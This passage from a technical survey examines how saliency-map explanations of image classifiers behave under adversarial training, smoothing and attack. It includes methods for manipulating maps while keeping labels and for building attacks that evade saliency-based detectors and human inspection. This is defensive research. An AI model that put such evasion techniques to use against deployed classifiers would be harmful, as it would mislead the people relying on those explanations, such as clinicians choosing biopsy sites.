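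$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\left(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\right)/\phi(x)\right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby images with the same predicted label, the division by $\phi(x)$ is separate for each pixel, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The group reads a higher score as a sign that explanations fluctuate even when the output hardly changes.

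But adversarial training is meant to keep the output from changing, which shrinks the score's denominator. If training halved the relative change in the map and cut the change in the logits to a third, the score would rise by half even though the map became steadier. Sparsity can also raise the score, because a pixel that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as one that goes from 1 to 2. When the group added noise to images and compared the maps directly, adversarial training made the maps more alike, and smoothing made them even more alike.

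Smoothing had almost no effect on the instability score for CIFAR-10. It helped more on Fashion MNIST, where the score rose from 11.03 to 13.12 with adversarial training and fell back to 11.77 with smoothing. On ImageNette, smoothing also raised the faithfulness score from 0.13 to 0.19, the largest gain in the study for the plain gradient. Part of that gain may come from the test itself. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR and ROAD connected with how blurry a map is, which smoothing is likely to affect.

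### What ratings of trust can show

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi also showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps from all three networks for ten Fashion MNIST images and ten CIFAR-10 images, without knowing which network was which. They rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with two statements, that the map gave enough information to understand the decision and that it made them trust the classification.

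| Average rating | Standard | Adversarially trained | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% chose the standard network's. This is much better evidence about how the maps look than a few pictures chosen by researchers. People with some expertise prefer the maps that robust training produces, and smoothing increases that preference a little.

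The ratings cannot show whether the maps are faithful, because the students could not know what the networks relied on. In a typical comment, a student praised a map because it "better matches the object", which is a judgement about the photograph. A guided backpropagation map might have earned similar praise even if the network had random weights. The students also gave the standard network's maps the lowest trust ratings, although that network made the fewest mistakes on clean images.

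A stricter study would give people a task they can get wrong, such as using the maps to find which of several networks is faulty. Shah and colleagues mention such an experiment, in which participants failed to identify the faulty networks from their maps and relied mainly on the networks' predictions.

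## How far the gradient at one image can be trusted

Saliency maps and FGSM perturbations both rely on a linear approximation of the network near the image. A map describes only infinitely small changes, for which the approximation is exact. An FGSM perturbation has a finite size, so the approximation must hold over that whole distance for the attack to work as predicted. If it doesn't hold, the output may change less than the gradient predicts. The gradient may also change, so that a nearly identical photograph gets a different map.

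### Linear pieces along a line

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function of the image. As long as no unit switches on or off, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, so its gradient stays the same. When a unit switches, the image has moved into another linear piece, usually with a different gradient.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) showed how to find every point on a straight line between two images where a unit switches on or off. If a unit's weighted sum is 2 at one end of the line and −3 at the other, the unit switches off two-fifths of the way along. The switches in one layer cut the line into segments, and within each segment the next layer's inputs change linearly, so the same calculation works layer by layer. The number of pieces can grow exponentially over a whole region of pixel space, but the method often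 took seconds along a line, even for networks with over 60,000 units.

They applied it to lines running from MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images to FGSM versions that the network labelled differently. The lines crossed many pieces, whereas each would have stayed within one if the network were linear over the whole step. They also tended to cross more pieces than lines of the same length in random directions. In one set of tests on standard networks, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings was 1.36, although about a quarter of the FGSM lines crossed fewer pieces than the random ones.

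The number of pieces matters little if they all have nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the rest of the line. The average error was over 250%. They conclude that this contradicts the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples.

In networks trained to resist attacks, the same change in the image crossed as few as one-fifth as many linear pieces as in ordinarily trained networks. A robust network's gradient may therefore hold over a larger region around the image, although having fewer pieces does not guarantee that their slopes differ less. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether being closer to linear makes a network robust or results from its robustness.

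### How an attack succeeds when the approximation is poor

The exact effect of a step $\delta$ is the sum of the effects of all the tiny steps along it:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta\; dt$$

Only the part of the gradient that lies along $\delta$ contributes to the gain. Suppose that the gradient is $(1, 1)$ at a two-pixel image and $(3, -2)$ over almost all of the step, and that the attacker raises both pixels by 0.1. The first gradient predicts a gain of 0.2, and the real gain is about 0.1. The gradient's relative error is $\|(2,-3)\|/\|(1,1)\|$, or 255%, but the attack still achieves about half the predicted gain, which is enough to cross a decision boundary if the image is close to one.

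The loss gradient can also grow longer along the step, which helps the attacker. With two classes, its length is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. If that probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the gradient can become fifty times as long without changing direction. An average error does not distinguish this growth from a change of direction. Sotoudeh and Thakur also chose images on which FGSM had succeeded, so their result does not show how often a poor approximation makes FGSM fail.

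So they have good evidence against strict linearity, but the gradient can still be useful to an attacker. Etmann and colleagues' finding that the linearised distance to the boundary tracks the distance an attack needs also suggests this. These errors affect a saliency map more than an attack, because the map displays every entry of the gradient, while the attack depends only on the gradient's component along the step.

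### Why a small change can redraw the map

The matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes from one image to the next. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which the derivative for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a small change $d$ in the image,

$$\nabla f(x+d) \approx \nabla f(x) + H d, \qquad f(x+d) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot d + \tfrac12\, d\cdot H d$$

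If $d$ is perpendicular to the gradient, the middle term of the second formula is zero. The output then changes in proportion to the square of the size of $d$, while the gradient changes in proportion to the size of $d$. When $d$ is small and the second derivatives are large, the map can change a great deal while the output changes little.

Take two pixels, with brightness again measured from mid-grey, and the score

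$$f(x) = x_1 + 50\,x_2^2$$

The gradient is $(1,\ 100x_2)$, and the only nonzero entry of $H$ is $H_{22} = 100$. At the image $(1, 0)$ the score is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the map marks only the first pixel. Darkening the first pixel by 0.02 and brightening the second by 0.02, about five brightness steps each, leaves the score at $0.98 + 50 \times 0.0004 = 1$. The gradient becomes $(1, 2)$, so the second pixel is now twice as bright on the map as the first.

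The perturbation that redrew the map has a length of 0.028. Bringing the score to zero takes a perturbation of length 1, about 35 times as long. A perturbation much too small to change a network's label can therefore still change its map.

(In a ReLU network the second derivatives are zero inside each piece, and the gradient jumps at the borders. Many small jumps close together have much the same effect as curvature.)

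### Changing the map while keeping the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for the perturbation within an L-infinity budget that changes the saliency map most without changing the predicted label. One version of the attack reduces the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the brightness in a region that the attacker chooses. Each takes 300 small steps along the signs of a gradient, as PGD does, but uses the gradient of the change in the map. Computing this gradient requires second derivatives, so they temporarily replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation, then tested the perturbed image on the original network.

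"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using a small network called SqueezeNet. It compared the saliency maps before and after each change to a photograph, measuring how many of the 1,000 brightest pixels stayed in the top 1,000 and how well the rankings of all the pixels agreed. Even random changes of 8 brightness steps left less than 30% of the top 1,000 in place on average. The deliberate attacks altered the maps far more, without significantly changing the network's confidence. In one photograph of a trailer truck, the bright region of the map moved from the truck to a cloud above it.

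Random noise changes the maps less than the drop in overlap suggests. If every bright spot moved by one pixel, the overlap could fall sharply while the map still looked the same to a reader. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, and that the shift in the centre of mass matched their impression of the change better than the overlap did. The attacks that moved the centre are therefore stronger evidence that the maps are unstable.

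Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a target of their choice. If $h(x)$ is the map, $h^t$ the target and $g(x)$ the network's output, they changed the image $x$ into an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second holds all the class outputs steady, which is a stricter condition than keeping the label. The tests covered six kinds of map on a standard VGG-16 network, with 100 ImageNet photographs for each. The target was usually the map of another photograph, so a picture of a dog, for instance, got the map of a cat. In another example, the map spelled out a sentence saying it had been manipulated. Every label stayed the same, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. The attack also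 worked on three other architectures.

*eXIAA* (2025) extends such tests to transformers. It attacks saliency maps and integrated gradients on a vision transformer and a ResNet18, using images from the runner-up class to build the perturbation.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the saliency method itself has not failed in these experiments. The map correctly gives the network's sensitivities at both the original and the altered image, and those sensitivities differ. This supports the view that the gradient accurately describes the network. But it is a problem for anyone who reads the map as the reason for the network's answer, because the answer and the visible content are the same in both images. A doctor who used the altered image's map to choose a biopsy site could choose the wrong one, even though the network had classified the image correctly.

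### Curvature as the cause

Ghorbani and colleagues explain the fragility with a model whose score is $S = h(w\cdot x)$, a weighted sum passed through a curved function $h$. Its gradient is $h'(w\cdot x)\,w$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes every entry of the gradient by the same proportion, $(w\cdot\delta)\,h''/h'$, which grows with the number of pixels for the sign step $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. The map's overall brightness therefore changes but its pattern does not, and the group divided each map by its total brightness, which would remove even that change. The curvature bound in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, which motivates that paper's stability scores, has the same limitation because it also assumes a single weighted sum. The pattern can change only if the network has at least two parts that respond to different pixels, as in the example with $x_1 + 50x_2^2$.

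In the one-sum model, the step that changes the gradient most is also the best attack on the score. In larger networks, the two steps can differ. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be perpendicular. Two random directions among 3,072 pixel values would also be nearly perpendicular, so the result shows only that an attack on the map doesn't have to resemble an attack on the label.

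All images with the same score form a surface in pixel space, and the gradient is always perpendicular to it. An attacker who changes the map but not the score moves along this surface, and the gradient turns as the surface bends. In the example, the surface is the curve $x_1 = 1 - 50x_2^2$, and the gradient turns by 63 degrees between the two images. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance travelled along the surface. In a ReLU network the surface has sharp kinks where the curvature is infinite, so the bound does not limit the change.

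### Smoothing the map

To remove the kinks, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a function called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

For large $\beta$ this function is almost the same as a ReLU, and for small $\beta$ it bends gradually. The bound on the curvature is proportional to $\beta$. They made the replacement only when computing the map, and left the network used for predictions unchanged. With $\beta$ around 1, the maps of manipulated images again looked like the original maps. When the attacker knew about the smoothing and attacked the smoothed map directly, the resulting map was further from the target, and the changes to the image were about as visible as before or slightly more so.

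The smoothed map is harder to manipulate, but it describes a different function from the one that classified the image. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that with small $\beta$ the gradient maps resemble those of other methods, including guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps hardly change when random weights replace the trained ones. A steadier map may therefore be less faithful to the model, and the manipulation tests do not measure faithfulness.

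Changing the classifier can avoid the mismatch. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes using smoother activation functions, such as softplus, because the bound on the network's second derivatives depends on how sharply these functions bend. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trains the network on images perturbed to change their saliency maps. On MNIST, this made the maps much steadier with little effect on accuracy.

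### What an ordinary attack does to the map

An ordinary attack is designed to change the predicted label, and any change to the saliency map is a side effect. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2021) compares two such attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. One changes a few pixels strongly, and the other, PGD, changes all pixels slightly.

After the few-pixel attack, the map for the wrong class concentrated on the altered pixels, while the map for the correct class hardly changed. PGD spread the brightness around the object for both classes. In the Grad-CAM heatmaps, the bright region for the predicted class stayed roughly where it had been after PGD, although the predicted class was now wrong, so the heatmap alone would give a reader little reason for suspicion.

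The evidence is a set of example pictures, and the saliency maps use guided backpropagation, which partly reconstructs the image. A conspicuous altered pixel might therefore show up in a map whether or not the network relied on it. But it should then also show up in the map for the correct class, and that map barely changed.

### Detecting attacked images

If attacks disturb the map, a program might recognise an attacked image by its map. In *On Detecting Adversarial Inputs with Entropy of Saliency Maps*, Yap, Xu and Prabhu used the map's Shannon entropy, which is higher when its brightness is more spread out. On ImageNet photographs, the average entropy was 15.27 for clean images, 15.46 after a targeted attack, and 15.50 or 15.51 after FGSM. The average is higher for attacked images, as expected, but we can't tell how many of them a threshold would catch without knowing how much individual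 images vary.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, trained a second network to classify images as clean or attacked, giving it both the image and its saliency map. It detected 99% to 100% of attacked MNIST digits, 91% to 98% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and 90% to 94% of attacked photographs from ten ImageNet classes. It did worse on attacks it had not been trained on, with accuracy as low as 64%. A detector trained on large perturbations could also miss small ones. The experiments did not include a detector trained on images alone, so they do not show how much the saliency map contributed.

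Other detectors alter the image and observe the effect. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, hid the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest. This usually changed the labels of attacked images but not those of clean ones. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, combined saliency maps with added noise and looked for inconsistent results.

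*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) also adds noise to an image, and measures how much the logits and the integrated-gradients map change. Its detector rejects the image if either change falls outside the normal range for clean images. On MNIST, noise changed the outputs for attacked images more than for clean ones, but on CIFAR-10 it changed them less. The table shows the detector's AUC on CIFAR-10, the probability that it scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

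| Attack | VGG, budget 8/255 | VGG, budget 64/255 | ResNet, budget 8/255 | ResNet, budget 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Repeated FGSM, 10 steps | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Detection was best at 64/255, a quarter of the brightness range, where people could notice the change. Averaged over all the attacks tested, PASA scored 0.80 on the VGG network and 0.93 on the ResNet, compared with 0.79 on both for MagNet, a detector that uses no saliency maps. On MNIST, MagNet scored higher, with 0.94 to PASA's 0.83. PASA needs no attacked images to set its thresholds, but the group chose the amount of noise by how well it detected attacks, so the method still partly depends on attacked images.

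It is also unclear how much information the map adds to the logits. Bhusal and colleagues show that, for a network with a single weighted sum, the change in integrated gradients is roughly proportional to the change in the logit, so the map adds little in that case.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

An attacker can add the detector to the problem he is solving. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, minimised

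$$\ell_{\text{label}}(x') + \lambda\,\|h(x') - h^t\|^2$$

within an L-infinity budget, where the first term is the loss for a wrong label of the attacker's choice. If the target $h^t$ is the map of the clean image, the altered image gets the wrong label and a normal-looking map. They report success against four types of explanation, including gradient maps, and on classifiers for skin cancer as well as ordinary photographs. This undermines any detector that only checks whether the map looks right, including a person who inspects it.

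Fooling one type of map usually did not fool the others, so one suggested defense is to check several at once. That makes the attack harder, but an attacker who knows which maps the defender uses can add a term for each to the attack's objective.

*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* cites tests in which two earlier detectors, which used no saliency maps, also fell to nearly 0% accuracy once attackers took them into account. The paper does not test its own detector this way. Bhusal and colleagues did test PASA against an attacker who knew about it, and report that it remained competitive and that evading it took more computation. The extra computation can deter some attackers, but it does not prevent the attack.

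### What averaging over many points gains

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. For random noise $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x+u)\right] = \nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+u)\right]$$

so the averaged map is the exact gradient of another function, the average score of the noisy copies. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a single ReLU unit and a suitable bell-shaped noise distribution, this gives the same gradient as replacing the ReLU with softplus. In deeper networks the two methods gave similar-looking maps, and SmoothGrad also made the maps harder to manipulate. It needs a separate gradient for each copy, typically 10 to 50 of them, whereas the softplus method needs only one.

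SmoothGrad's averaging removes fluctuations in the gradient that are narrower than the noise. Suppose the score is $x_1 + 0.001\sin(1000x_2)$. The second entry of the gradient is $\cos(1000x_2)$, which falls from 1 to 0 when $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.0016, less than half a brightness step. With noise of standard deviation 0.01 and 50 copies, the average of this entry is close to zero, give or take 0.1, for any $x_2$. Averaging does not reduce the effect of broad curvature. For the score $x_1 + 50x_2^2$, the noise raises the second entry of the gradient on some copies and lowers it on others, and these changes cancel on average. The averaged gradient is still $(1,\ 100x_2)$, so the map is as easy to change as before.

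In that example, the map from integrated gradients hardly changes. Starting from the mid-grey image $(0,0)$, the method gives the pixels values of $x_1$ and $50x_2^2$, which are $(1, 0)$ for the original image and $(0.98, 0.02)$ for the altered one. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise found that integrated gradients was the hardest to attack of the three methods they compared, although they could still change its maps considerably.

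Programs approximate the integral by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. The usual advice is to use enough points for the pixels' values to add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested this advice against the exact integral, which they could compute because the gradient is constant within each linear piece and they knew where every piece began and ended. On three CIFAR-10 networks, maps that followed the advice differed from the exact ones by 24% to 45% on average. Errors at individual pixels can cancel in the total, so a correct total does not guarantee a correct map. Averaging the gradients at both ends of each interval (the trapezoidal rule), instead of using only the gradient at the start, reduced the number of points needed for an error below 5%, for instance from 137 to 92 on the smallest network.

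Even when computed exactly, integrated gradients measures something different from the plain gradient. It divides the difference in score between the photograph and the baseline among the pixels. For the altered image $(0.98, 0.02)$, it attributes only 2% of the score to the second pixel, yet brightening that pixel slightly would now raise the score twice as fast as brightening the first. An attacker planning the next small step needs to know these rates.
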